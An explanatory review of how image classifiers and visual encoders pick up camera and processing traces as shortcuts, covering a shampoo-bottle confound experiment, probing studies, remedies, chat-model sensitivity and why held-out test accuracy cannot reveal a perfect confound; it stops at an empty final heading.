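The task was to tell which of two makers had produced a shampoo bottle from the batch code on its underside. The makers used different industrial printers, but the differences in print are so slight that even trained experts struggle to see them. The set contains 3,090 photos, cropped tightly around the code to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Four people took them in one room under controlled lighting with an iPhone, a Samsung, a Huawei, a Redmi and a Vivo. Each person photographed the same number of bottles from each maker and with each phone, so the maker could not be inferred from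 the phone or the photographer's habits.

Jackson and colleagues then created a confound by leaving photos out. In the confounded training set, all photos of maker 1 came from the iPhone or the Samsung, and all photos of maker 2 from the Huawei or the Redmi. A second reduced set contained photos of both makers, but only from the iPhone and the Samsung. The test photos, a random tenth of the collection, always included all five phones and both makers in equal measure. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over four training runs, of five common networks pretrained on ImageNet.

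| Network | Naming the phone | Maker, five phones, no confound | Maker, two phones, no confound | Maker, confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 50.5% |
| ResNet101 | 91.3% | 96.9% | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 99.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 51.8% |
| AlexNet | 94.5% | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.3% |
| VGG16 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 55.6% |

Guessing between two makers is right 50% of the time. Because of the confound, the networks therefore learned almost none of what they could otherwise have learned about the print. A lack of photos cannot explain this, because the two reduced sets were about the same size, each containing four of the ten combinations of phone and maker.

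The results for each phone show that the confounded ResNet34 had learned to tell the phones apart instead of the makers. It classified every iPhone and Samsung photo as "maker 1" and almost all Huawei and Redmi photos as "maker 2". Each phone's photos were split equally between the two makers, so about half of these classifications were correct for each phone. The training set had no Vivo photos, so the network had not learned to link that phone to either maker. It classified the Vivo photos as a fairly even mix of the two makers, and 54% of those classifications were correct. Being unfamiliar with a phone does not by itself explain such low accuracy, because the ResNet34 trained on iPhone and Samsung photos without the confound did almost as well on the three phones that were new to it.

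Jackson and colleagues also trained ResNet34 on each task separately. It learned to recognise makers quickly and phones even faster, which fits the idea that a network relies on the cue that is easier to learn. ResNet101 fits this idea slightly less well, because it named phones less accurately than makers, yet its accuracy still fell to 50.5% under the confound. But the shortcut only requires telling one pair of phones from the other pair, which is easier than naming all five.

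### Which trace gave the phones away

To find the trace, Jackson and colleagues removed possible cues one at a time. Most of these tests used networks trained to name the phone, so they show which traces are enough to identify it. The confounded maker network may have used other traces.

Each phone corrects colours differently, which would be an easy cue under constant lighting. The researchers randomly changed hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training. ResNet34 still identified the phone correctly 99.2% of the time, and results on grey pictures were about the same. These networks can therefore identify the phone without colour. But accuracy fell from 94.5% to 76.8% for AlexNet and from 97.4% to 88.3% for VGG16. Those two received pictures shrunk to 224 pixels, while the other three networks received the full 1,024. Colour seems to matter more when fine detail is gone, as it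 is in many ordinary classifiers.

**Lens distortion.** The researchers turned each picture into a black-and-white mask that kept little more than the printed dots. A lens that bends the picture should change the spacing of those dots. Four of the five networks named the phone correctly from the masks only 19% to 27% of the time, where guessing gives 20%, and Jackson and colleagues took this as largely ruling out distortion. But those four networks also failed at the intended task, identifying the maker correctly only 49% to 53% of the time. Perhaps they could learn very little from the masks, which would make their failure to name the phone weak evidence against distortion. The fifth network, VGG16, was above chance on both tasks, at 38.4% for phones and 61.6% for makers, so the masks kept some information about the phone.

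A better argument against distortion comes from networks that received only a random 32 by 32 pixel square, about a thousandth of the picture. A patch that small leaves hardly any room for bent lines, yet InceptionV3 identified the phone correctly 94.8% of the time, and ResNet34, the weakest network, did so 66.5% of the time. The patch's position in the picture made no difference on average, and even empty patches often worked. Some fine texture spread across the whole picture must therefore be enough to identify the phone. Distortion could still be an additional cue in the full picture.

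The sensor's fingerprint is also a fine texture, but it differs from one part of the sensor to another. Networks that rely on it and were trained only on the left halves of the pictures should therefore fail on the right halves. ResNet34 reached 99.2% on the right halves and InceptionV3 reached 99.9%, which is convincing evidence that these large-input networks don't rely on the fingerprint. AlexNet and VGG16 dropped to 81.8% and 85.1%, but the fingerprint is an unlikely reason because they receive shrunken pictures.

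**Chromatic aberration** produces colour fringes along contours, so it should be absent from flat areas and grey pictures. The networks succeeded on both, which suggests they can use other cues. The flat areas are stronger evidence of this because grey pictures can retain a trace of the aberration. The lens forms an image of a slightly different size in each colour, and averaging these images into grey leaves a faint blur.

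A further test by Jackson and colleagues did include the confounded maker network. They calculated faint changes to a picture that would flip a network's answer from one maker to the other. For a network trained without the confound, the changes were concentrated around the batch code and other visible features such as the bottle's seam. For the confounded network, they formed pink and green bands in flat, empty areas and a rainbow-like band along the top. This again counts against the idea that the network relied on fringes at contours, but the bands' tints suggest that colour may have played some part after all.

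After ruling out other causes, Jackson and colleagues are left with the phones' internal processing, such as sharpening and compression. They call the result inconclusive because a definite answer would require full knowledge of the cameras. Their list of possible causes also omits random noise, which is stronger in some phones than in others and about equally strong on the left and right of a picture. Noise remains when colour is removed and appears in empty patches, so a network could use it and pass every one of these tests, although noise reduction inside the phone would also affect it.

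We can learn even less from the experiment about the difference between a zoom lens and a phone. All five cameras were phones, and they photographed a nearly flat surface from close up, so perspective and background blur, two of the strongest traces of a long lens, hardly varied. If the code was near the middle of the frame, the tight crops also reduced any lens effects that grow towards the edge. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) used cropping deliberately for this purpose. Its network, which learned by comparing pieces of a photo with the shrunken whole, had also picked up chromatic aberration, and cropping to the central region first was one way to weaken that cue.

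A zoom lens might well be easier for a network to learn than the texture in the bottle photos, because a blurred background is a coarse cue that covers much of the picture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, in tasks that depend on texture, networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better. Jackson and colleagues had balanced lighting, room and photographer, which left few coarse cues to the phone. Their bottle photos cannot test whether a network would favour background blur.

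### When the correlation is partial

In the bottle experiment, phone and maker either coincided completely or had nothing to do with each other. Most collections lie somewhere between, and a few discordant photos do not protect a network. Nam and colleagues varied the share of training photos in which the type of blur or noise matched the object:

| Matching training photos | Accuracy when the link is gone |
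|---|---|
| No link | 80% |
| 95% | 41% |
| 98% | 28% |
| 99% | 21% |
| 99.5% | 17% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. When 95% of the training photos matched, 2,500 did not, yet accuracy still fell by almost half. The strength of the trace also mattered. With 99% matching photos, accuracy was 32% for the mildest blur and noise and 21% for the strongest, though milder faults also leave the objects easier to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gradual decline when JPEG settings were tied to ImageNet classes.

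Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when discordant photos are numerous enough. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

cost of stating the rule + number of photos × cost per photo of correcting its predictions

A simple rule takes few bits to state, but the bits needed to correct its mistakes add up as the collection grows. Suppose a rule for recognising herons never makes a mistake but takes 1,000 more bits to state than the lens rule (an invented figure). If 95% of the photos follow the habit, correcting the lens rule takes an average of 0.29 bits per photo. The heron rule therefore takes fewer bits in total after 1,000/0.29, or about 3,500 photos.

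| Photos that follow the habit | Cost of the lens rule per photo | Photos needed before the bird rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 1,200 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 3,500 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 12,400 |
| 100% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

With 2,000 photos, the network learns the lens rule if the lens matches the label in 95% of them, but learns the bird rule if it matches in 75%. More photos from the same photographers leave the lens rule just as accurate, but they can make the bird rule worth learning, so more data can sometimes help with a confound. It doesn't help when the correlation is perfect, as in the confounded bottle set.

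Marty and colleagues tested their account on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was small or large, and colour was the easier but less reliable cue. They predicted the size of training set at which networks would switch from colour to shape. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed sizes were closely correlated (0.976). Real networks switched gradually, though, and used both cues during the transition.

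More training data can also make a network more likely to learn the confound. In another version, each picture carried one of many small watermarks, which together predicted the label better than the digit did but took more data to learn. Networks trained on medium-sized sets relied on the digit, while those trained on large sets relied on the watermarks. The faint traces of dozens of camera models could conceivably have the same effect.

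The strength of the correlation also affects the speed of learning. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), a confound's early influence is proportional to the difference between how often it appears in each class. For the zoom lens that difference is 950 − 50 = 900 photos, and with a split of 75 to 25 it would be 500. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial patterns and found that the strength of the correlation had little effect on the time needed to learn the intended pattern until it passed a threshold, after which that time rose steeply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the intended pattern perfectly even when the confound matched the label 99% of the time.

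Real collections are limited, so a large network can also memorise the exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes how such networks use the confound for the majority and memorise the rest, especially when the majority is large. In the heron collection, half of the remaining training signal for learning shape came from the 100 discordant photos. If the network memorises them, for instance by a particular twig in each, that half disappears too.

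Even a network that has learned the object can keep the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of units in the network handled the confound and the intended pattern, and that the confound units remained after the others had formed. Hermann and colleagues measured the consequence on Waterbirds images in which the bird itself predicted the label with 99% reliability. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy rose on birds in their usual setting and fell on birds in the wrong one. The networks gave the background far more weight than the statistically best classifier would, although some weight is reasonable when the background carries information.

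## Camera traces in large pretrained image models

The networks that Jackson and colleagues trained on shampoo bottles had already been trained on ImageNet. Developers now usually build a classifier from a pretrained network. The developer of a bird app, for example, might download a visual encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers called an embedding. The developer then trains only a small classifier on the embeddings, often leaving the encoder unchanged, or "frozen". If the embedding already contains information about the camera, the small classifier can learn the lens rule without learning to detect a lens.

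### Encoded or used

A model encodes a trace if a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's embeddings, can read the trace more accurately than by guessing. A system uses a trace if the trace changes the system's answers in its actual task. Many traces are encoded but have no noticeable effect on those answers.

Whether an encoded camera trace does harm depends on how large it is relative to the content and on which photos the system compares. Suppose an encoder's embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a heron and 0 for a pigeon, and the second is L for a zoom lens and 0 for a phone. A probe can identify the lens perfectly as long as L isn't zero. Now suppose an app labels a new photo by finding the most similar photo in a labelled collection, where all the herons were taken with zoom lenses and all the pigeons with phones. A phone photo of a heron is at distance L from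 the herons in the collection and distance 1 from the pigeons, so the app outputs "heron" if L is 0.3 and "pigeon" if L is 1.2. If the collection also includes a single phone photo of a heron, the app is right in both cases, because that photo is at distance 0 from the new one.

### What probes can read

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) probed 47 frozen encoders. Of these, 24 were trained on images with captions, as CLIP is, 11 on images with class labels, and 12 on images alone (self-supervised learning).

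Processing traces were easier to test because the researchers could create them. They gave each ImageNet photo one of six JPEG settings at random and trained a probe to predict the setting. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, but probes on the best CLIP-type encoders were right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on these encoders also exceeded 80% for predicting which of three degrees of sharpening, or three of resizing, had been applied. Probes on self-supervised encoders were generally the least accurate.

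The camera that took a photo can't be changed afterwards, so to study acquisition traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photos with their EXIF metadata, dating from January 2000 to August 2024. They call this set FlickrExif. They included at most ten photos per photographer per month and kept each photographer's photos in either the training set or the test set.

The probes could still have inferred the camera from the scene. For example, Ramos and colleagues note that night photos tend to have a high ISO value (the setting for the sensor's sensitivity to light). A probe for ISO might therefore only be telling night from day. To prevent this, they covered the middle 90% of every picture. They checked that this hid enough of the scene by testing how well the encoders could still recognise ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell almost to chance.

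When only the border of each image was left, probes on most CLIP-type encoders still distinguished smartphones from other cameras with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ConvNeXt encoders trained on class labels also did well. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, did much worse, and the self-supervised encoders were close to chance on most camera properties. Vignetting and coloured fringes are strongest at the border, so the test may overstate traces that come from the lens. It may also understate traces that need a large area, such as background blur.

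The 70% may not all come from the cameras themselves. The smartphones in this test came from makers such as Apple, Google and Xiaomi, and the other cameras from makers such as Canon and Nikon. Hardly any of the phone photos can be from the early 2000s, while photos from the other cameras cover the whole period. People may also edit photos from a good camera more heavily before uploading them. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a file's age or the editing software. This matters little for an audit, because a classifier could exploit those traces too, but it makes the figure weak evidence about lenses.

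When Ramos and colleagues left the pictures uncovered, the probes became more accurate. They suggest that a picture's content helps predict the camera settings, which would mean that ordinary Flickr photos contain the kind of correlation that the heron table illustrates. They also tested ImageNet-ES, which consists of ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from a television screen under different camera settings. Probes could predict the aperture, ISO and shutter speed well above chance from all three kinds of encoder. The settings covered a much wider range, with ISO values up to 12,800 instead of 3,200, so the differences were probably easier to detect. The self-supervised encoders are therefore less sensitive to camera settings than the others, but they still pick them up.

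### When the camera outweighs the scene

To find out whether encoded traces also affect predictions, Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet photos by their nearest neighbours, as in the two-number example. They processed the labelled photos differently for each test photo. In one arrangement, photos of the right class had the same JPEG setting as the test photo, and photos of all other classes had a different one. In the other, the wrong classes shared the test photo's setting and the right class did not. The difference in accuracy between the two arrangements measures how much the trace interferes with classification by content. It would be zero for an encoder unaffected by JPEG settings.

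JPEG compression affected the encoders most, followed by sharpening and resizing. CLIP-type encoders were again the most affected and self-supervised ones the least. In one example with a CLIP-type ConvNeXt, four of a photo's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class when all photos had the same processing setting. The number rose to eight when only the right class shared the test photo's setting, and fell to two when only the wrong classes did.

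Two further arrangements are closer to what developers normally check. In one, all the labelled photos had the same setting and the test photo had another. In the other, the labelled photos had random settings. Accuracy in both was only slightly lower than with no differences in settings. An encoder can therefore pass an ordinary robustness test, which measures how much accuracy drops when the test pictures are compressed, and still fail when compression correlates with the class.

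For cameras, the researchers built a set called PairCams. It consists of 730 pairs of photos, each showing the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Flash was off and exposure was automatic. The task was to find a photo's partner in a collection:

- In the neutral version, the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the partner, so the camera gave no reason to prefer one over another.
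- In the hard version, the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query, and only the partner came from the other type.

Every encoder did worse in the hard version, and the accuracy of CLIP-type encoders fell most. One that found the partner almost every time in the neutral version fell below 85% in the hard one. For more than 15% of the queries, it rated a photo of something else as more similar to the query than a nearly identical photo of the same thing, just because a camera similar to the query's had taken it. The distraction measure for cameras is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

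It would be hard to ask for a cleaner demonstration that a camera trace is used.

PairCams has limits. The phones date from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the pairs differ in age as well as type. Most of the older cameras were compacts, and only 80 photos came from a single-lens reflex camera, so the set hardly tests the contrast between a phone and a long zoom lens. A nearest-neighbour search also weights all the numbers in the embedding equally, whereas a trained classifier can learn to ignore the camera. It will do so only if ignoring the camera helps it classify its training photos, and in the heron collection, using the camera helps instead.

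Even the settings of a single camera can change a network's answers. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 arrangements of everyday objects with one Canon camera under controlled lighting, taking 37,558 photos with varying aperture, shutter speed and ISO. They grouped photos whose settings differed but let in the same amount of light, so that the pictures looked nearly the same. They then counted the groups in which a network's accuracy fluctuated by more than its average. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this means the network was right on some photos in the group but on fewer than about half. Even the five best classifiers met this criterion in nearly 10% of the groups. The measure leaves out groups where the network was mostly right but sometimes wrong, so the share of groups with any inconsistency is probably higher.

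### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues guessed that the cause was a lack of augmentation, which means randomly altering pictures during training so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. Self-supervised encoders are usually trained with heavy augmentation, and CLIP-type encoders with very little. When the researchers trained a CLIP-type encoder with random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring, probes detected processing traces much less accurately. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. SigLIP doesn't fit this explanation well, because it encodes less about the camera than CLIP even though it was also trained without heavy augmentation.

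Augmentation can explain why a network fails to discard camera and processing traces, but not why it learns them. Stojnić and colleagues propose that networks learn these traces because they correlate with what the training images show. They measured this correlation in two large collections.

In ImageNet, the link between JPEG settings and class labels, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class version and 0.067 for the larger version, which has about 21,000 classes. Both values are tiny and probably partly due to chance. When there are more classes than settings, chance alone gives a V of about √((classes − 1)/photos), which is roughly 0.03 for the smaller version and 0.04 for the larger. Unless the published figures already correct for this, the real link is weaker than they suggest, though still stronger in the larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version were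 consistently more sensitive to both processing and cameras, but the two versions also differ in size and number of classes, so the comparison can't show whether the stronger link is the cause.

LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, has no class labels, so Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of about 40 million of its pictures into 6,238 topics and compared these with the EXIF metadata. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Apertures differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear, and exposure times between pictures of birds and kitchens. The 40 million are the pictures that still had their metadata, out of about two billion in the collection. The correlation may be stronger or weaker in the rest, which can't be measured this way without metadata.

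To test the cause directly, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training photos. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each class and varied the share of photos that received their class's setting. The rest got a random one. About 45 of the 1,000 classes shared each setting, so even when every photo received its class's setting, the setting could only narrow the choice to about 45 classes.

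The stronger the link, the more accurately a probe could read the JPEG setting from the trained network, and the more the network relied on the setting instead of the content. Accuracy fell on ordinary test photos and rose on test photos with the same artificial link. Probes for resizing, camera maker and aperture also improved, which was more surprising because the researchers had tied none of these to the classes. The network had apparently learned to preserve fine detail in general. Repeating the experiment with 13 degrees of resizing instead of JPEG settings gave similar results.

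The researchers also placed probes at different depths in the network. In every network they tested, traces were readable after the first two of five blocks of layers. The traces became less readable in the deeper blocks of a network trained on the original ImageNet, but more readable in those of a network trained with a strong link between JPEG compression and the labels. An ordinary network therefore picks up the trace early and then partly discards it, unless the trace helps predict the labels.

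The researchers could not alter the photos to test the effect of camera settings, so they varied which photos they used. They drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each from LAION and trained a CLIP-type encoder from scratch on each one. In the baseline subset, drawn at random, the association between the topic and the combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO had a Cramér's V of 0.255. They strengthened the association to 0.396 in the second subset by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination, and weakened it to 0.166 in the third by evening out the topics within each combination.

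The encoder trained on the subset with the stronger correlation was the most distracted by camera type and the worst at recognising content. The one trained on the subset with the weaker correlation tended to be the least distracted and was the best at recognising content. Two other network designs showed the same pattern. The probe results were less conclusive, and camera settings showed no clear tendency to become more readable as the correlation grew. Stojnić and colleagues consider distraction the more important signal. That seems right, since an encoder can carry the same information but rely on it more, which also makes a probe alone a poor guide to the danger. Selecting 40 topics for each combination changes the variety of the pictures as well as the correlation, and this might account for some of the loss in recognition.

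### Two remedies

Stojnić and colleagues tried one remedy that works during training and one for encoders that already exist.

Augmenting the training images with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey reduced networks' sensitivity to both processing and cameras. Blurring alone made them much less sensitive to processing but had little effect on their sensitivity to cameras.

The other remedy adds a linear layer after a frozen encoder. The layer multiplies the embedding by a table of numbers, so it can shrink whatever part carries the trace. In the two-number example, it could multiply the lens number by 0.1 and leave the bird number alone. Training alternates between two steps, repeated ten times. In the first, a probe learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. In the second, the probe stays fixed and the layer changes to make the probe's predictions as uncertain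 as possible. Two further terms in the loss keep the new embedding close to the old one and push apart the embeddings of pictures that share only their JPEG setting.

The table gives their results for a ResNet50 network trained on the original ImageNet. The distraction rows are differences in percentage points.

| | Standard training | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ImageNet classes | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
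| Probe for JPEG setting (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe for resizing (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Probe for camera maker (guessing: 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Each remedy lowers accuracy by about one point here, although the linear layer did not lower it on the large public encoders the researchers tried. Together the remedies remove most of the distraction caused by processing and about half of that caused by camera type. The camera maker can still be identified well above chance, so a classifier trained on a collection like the heron photos could still learn to use it.

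The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and of the camera. This helps developers because anyone can recompress a photo, while camera labels are scarce. However, the result conflicts with a 2023 paper. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found that suppressing one shortcut made networks rely more on others. Both findings could be correct. The 2023 paper dealt with visible cues such as watermarks, which have little in common. JPEG compression, resizing and sharpening all alter fine detail, so a layer that suppresses fine detail would weaken the influence of all three. Stojnić and colleagues didn't measure whether their encoders came to rely more on backgrounds or watermarks, so their results don't rule this out.

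If camera traces are a shortcut, removing them should improve accuracy on pictures that differ from the training data. The researchers tested this on three datasets. Augmentation raised ResNet50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, which has artificial faults such as noise and blur; from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons and other renderings; and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains are weak evidence about camera traces, because training on grey pictures should help with pencil sketches anyway. The linear layer is a better test because it was trained without grey pictures. It raised accuracy in many cases, especially with the encoders most sensitive to traces, but sometimes lowered the accuracy of less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

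### Why the same sensitivity exposes generated images

A picture from an image generator has never passed through a lens or a sensor, and it can differ from a photograph in fine detail that people don't notice. An encoder can help detect the difference only if it keeps that detail. Earlier work had found that frozen CLIP embeddings are good at separating generated pictures from real ones, and Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was because CLIP is sensitive to cameras.

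Stojnić and colleagues tested this with the networks from their JPEG experiment. The network trained on the original ImageNet separated real from generated pictures with an average accuracy of 57.3% across 19 sets, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained with a strong link between JPEG setting and class did noticeably better, although the same training had made them worse at recognising objects. A remedy that suits a bird app could therefore make a detector of fakes less accurate.

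They also trained a network only on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. They expected the network to have little sensitivity to traces, but a probe could still predict the JPEG setting with 29.9% accuracy, and resizing distracted the network by 6.1 points. They suggest that the generator reproduces the camera and processing traces in its training data, including how those traces correlate with content.

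A simpler possibility is that a network trained on photos with only one JPEG setting never had to learn to ignore the others. This would also affect one result of the JPEG experiment. When the researchers gave every photo a random setting, the probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, below its accuracy for the original ImageNet, and they took the difference as a sign of natural correlations in ImageNet. But random recompression is a form of augmentation and could have caused the drop. Neither the LAION results nor the steady rise in distraction as the link grew stronger depends on this comparison.

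### Do chat models inherit the traces?

A chat model that accepts pictures usually contains a visual encoder, often of the CLIP or SigLIP type. A smaller component, the projector, converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Camera traces in the encoder's output could therefore reach the language model, but the projector might discard them or the language model might not use them.

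*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested chat models on the slant of textured surfaces. From the visual output of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a probe could predict the camera's field of view, which is closely related to focal length, with an R² of 0.884, accounting for 88% of the variation. Probes could also read the slant, but the models failed when asked about it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment*, found a similar gap with processing faults. They asked the chat model mPLUG-Owl2 whether a picture was clean or had one of seven faults, including blur, noise and compression. It was right 15% of the time, barely better than guessing, and mostly answered "blur". When they retrained only the projector, accuracy rose to 72%. The encoder had not changed, so its output must have already contained the information.

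The gap may exist partly because chat models lack words for camera traces. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), these models compare visual details much better when they can name them, even where their internal representations retain the details either way. Few captions on the web mention a photo's demosaicing pattern or sharpening.

Current models are also poor at identifying cameras. In *MediaStormBench-CameraLog*, Mai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models frames from 330 professional video clips, without metadata, and asked them to name the camera's log curve, the maker's formula for squeezing a wide range of brightness into the recorded values. The best models were right 20% of the time, compared with 16% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy in naming the camera's brand ranged from 14% to 22%, compared with 16% for always answering DJI, the drone maker.

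The mistakes suggest that the models inferred the camera from the scene. They named the right brand 71% of the time on clips recorded with DJI's curve, which are often filmed from the air, but only 1% of the time on 35 clips from Nikon cameras that recorded in another maker's format. When Mai and colleagues converted the same frame to 11 different curves, most models gave the same answer for more than half of the versions. The pixels contained usable information, since a small network trained for the task was right on 45% of the converted frames, compared with at most 8% for the chat models. *ShotBench* (2025) reports a related weakness in somewhat older models, most of which struggled to tell a zoom from a camera moving closer, a distinction that depends on perspective.

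But the camera may still influence a model that can't name it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 13 open chat models on their photos of everyday objects, and all of them were sensitive to small changes in camera settings. One of the strongest, DeepSeek-VL-7B, was very consistent when it chose the type of object from a list, but on the other questions its answers were inconsistent, by their criterion, for 10% to 20% of the groups of similar photos. The effect varied unpredictably with the wording of the question.

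JPEG compression can also matter. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine chat models on which of two marked points was closer to the camera. Changing the JPEG quality, mostly in ways people can hardly see, considerably reordered the models' ranking on this depth test but barely changed it on a general test of knowledge about pictures. The depth test had only about a hundred questions and several models were about one point apart, so one or two different answers could swap their places.

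These experiments show that small differences in settings or processing can change a chat model's answers, but none of them correlated the camera with the correct answer, as PairCams did for encoders. We therefore don't know how often a chat model would mistake a heron for a pigeon because the photo came from a phone. Asking the model which camera took the photo wouldn't tell us, because it may guess from the scene, and a camera trace can affect its other answers even if it can't identify the trace.

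## Why test accuracy does not reveal the confound

Most developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set. If the lens and the class always go together, that figure can't show which of them the classifier has learned. The argument runs as follows:

1. The test photos come from the same collection as the training photos.
2. In that collection, every heron photo comes from a zoom lens and every pigeon photo from a phone.
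3. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the lens therefore give the same answer on every test photo.
4. Rules that give the same answers have the same accuracy, so no accuracy figure from that test set can tell them apart.

A larger test set or a different random split does not change this. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a paper on detecting fake news and sarcasm, makes the same objection to the usual split into 80% training and 20% test data, which leaves a shortcut just as common in both parts.

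The shampoo bottle experiment shows how far off test accuracy can be. The confounded ResNet34 was right about half the time on test photos that paired every phone with both makers. If Jackson and colleagues had instead tested it on a held-out tenth of the confounded collection, the phone would have matched the maker in every photo, and the network, which relied on the phone, would have scored close to 100%.

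Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Two rules can fit every example in a collection but disagree on a share D of a set of new inputs. Someone who knows only the collection must make the same predictions about the new inputs whichever rule is true. Where the rules disagree, the prediction is wrong for at least one of them, so the two error rates add up to at least D and the larger is at least D/2. In the phone app, half the photos show herons, and the bird rule and the lens rule disagree on all of these. Any prediction of the app's answers based only on the held-out photos will therefore be wrong at least a quarter of the time under one of the two rules, however many held-out photos there are.

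They also tested this on pictures of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. One digit is a pointer that selects one of the other two, and the label says whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures, digits from 5 up were close to red and smaller ones close to green, so colour alone was enough to get every label right. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no mistakes on held-out pictures. The researchers then changed a single digit, either by recolouring it or by replacing a digit of 5 or more with a smaller one, or the reverse. The networks disagreed with the rule based on shape on 26% of the edited pictures, which is as often as the rule based on colour disagrees with it.

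A network that relies on the shortcut can even score higher on held-out pictures. In another part of the study, networks trained on perfectly matched colours scored 100.0% on held-out pictures, while networks trained on pictures where colour was useless scored 98.7%. A developer who picked the network with the highest score would therefore pick one that relies on colour.

### A few discordant photos barely move the score

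The premise that lens and class always coincide is the easiest to dispute. It held in the industrial project behind the bottle experiment, but most collections contain some photos taken with a lens usually used for another class. The lens rule and the object rule disagree on those photos, so the held-out score depends slightly on which rule the classifier uses.

But real classifiers usually mix cues and make mistakes of many kinds, so the score is hard to interpret. Here are two invented classifiers for the heron collection, where 5% of the photos are discordant:

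| | Right on ordinary photos | Right on discordant photos | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in the phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 99% | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Classifier B | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Held-out accuracy is 0.95 times the first column plus 0.05 times the second. In the app, where all the herons are discordant and all the pigeons are ordinary, accuracy is the average of the two columns. Classifier A relies heavily on the lens but has the same held-out accuracy as B.

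The test set does contain evidence of the confound, though. Of its 400 photos, 20 are discordant, and A gets 8 of these right while B gets about 19. Someone who thought to sort the mistakes by lens would probably notice the confound, provided that the photos still have a record of the lens.

Discordant photos can help more in training than in the test. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random colour, the networks' disagreement with the shape rule on edited pictures fell to 3% as the training set grew. This is encouraging, but the digits are simple and the exceptions were random. In a photo collection, the exceptions may all come from one park or one photographer, which would make them easier to memorise.

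A small difference between two scores can also come from the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the photos. If 98% of the photos follow the habit, a perfect bird recogniser beats the lens rule by only two points, and luck with the seed can produce a gap of that size. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons of medical image classifiers whose accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between two such classifiers has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. Even with an endless test set, the gap would have to exceed about 2.3 points (1.645 × 1.4) for the chance of a wrong ranking to fall below 5%. With real test sets, the required gap in the simulation is more than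 3 points.

The assumed 1 point came from studies with a few hundred pictures each. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in larger collections, and that seems to be right. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos with 10,000 for testing, and the standard deviation in accuracy was between 0.3 and 0.5 points. For a collection of 2,000 birds, 1 point is probably the better guide.

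### Equal scores, different networks

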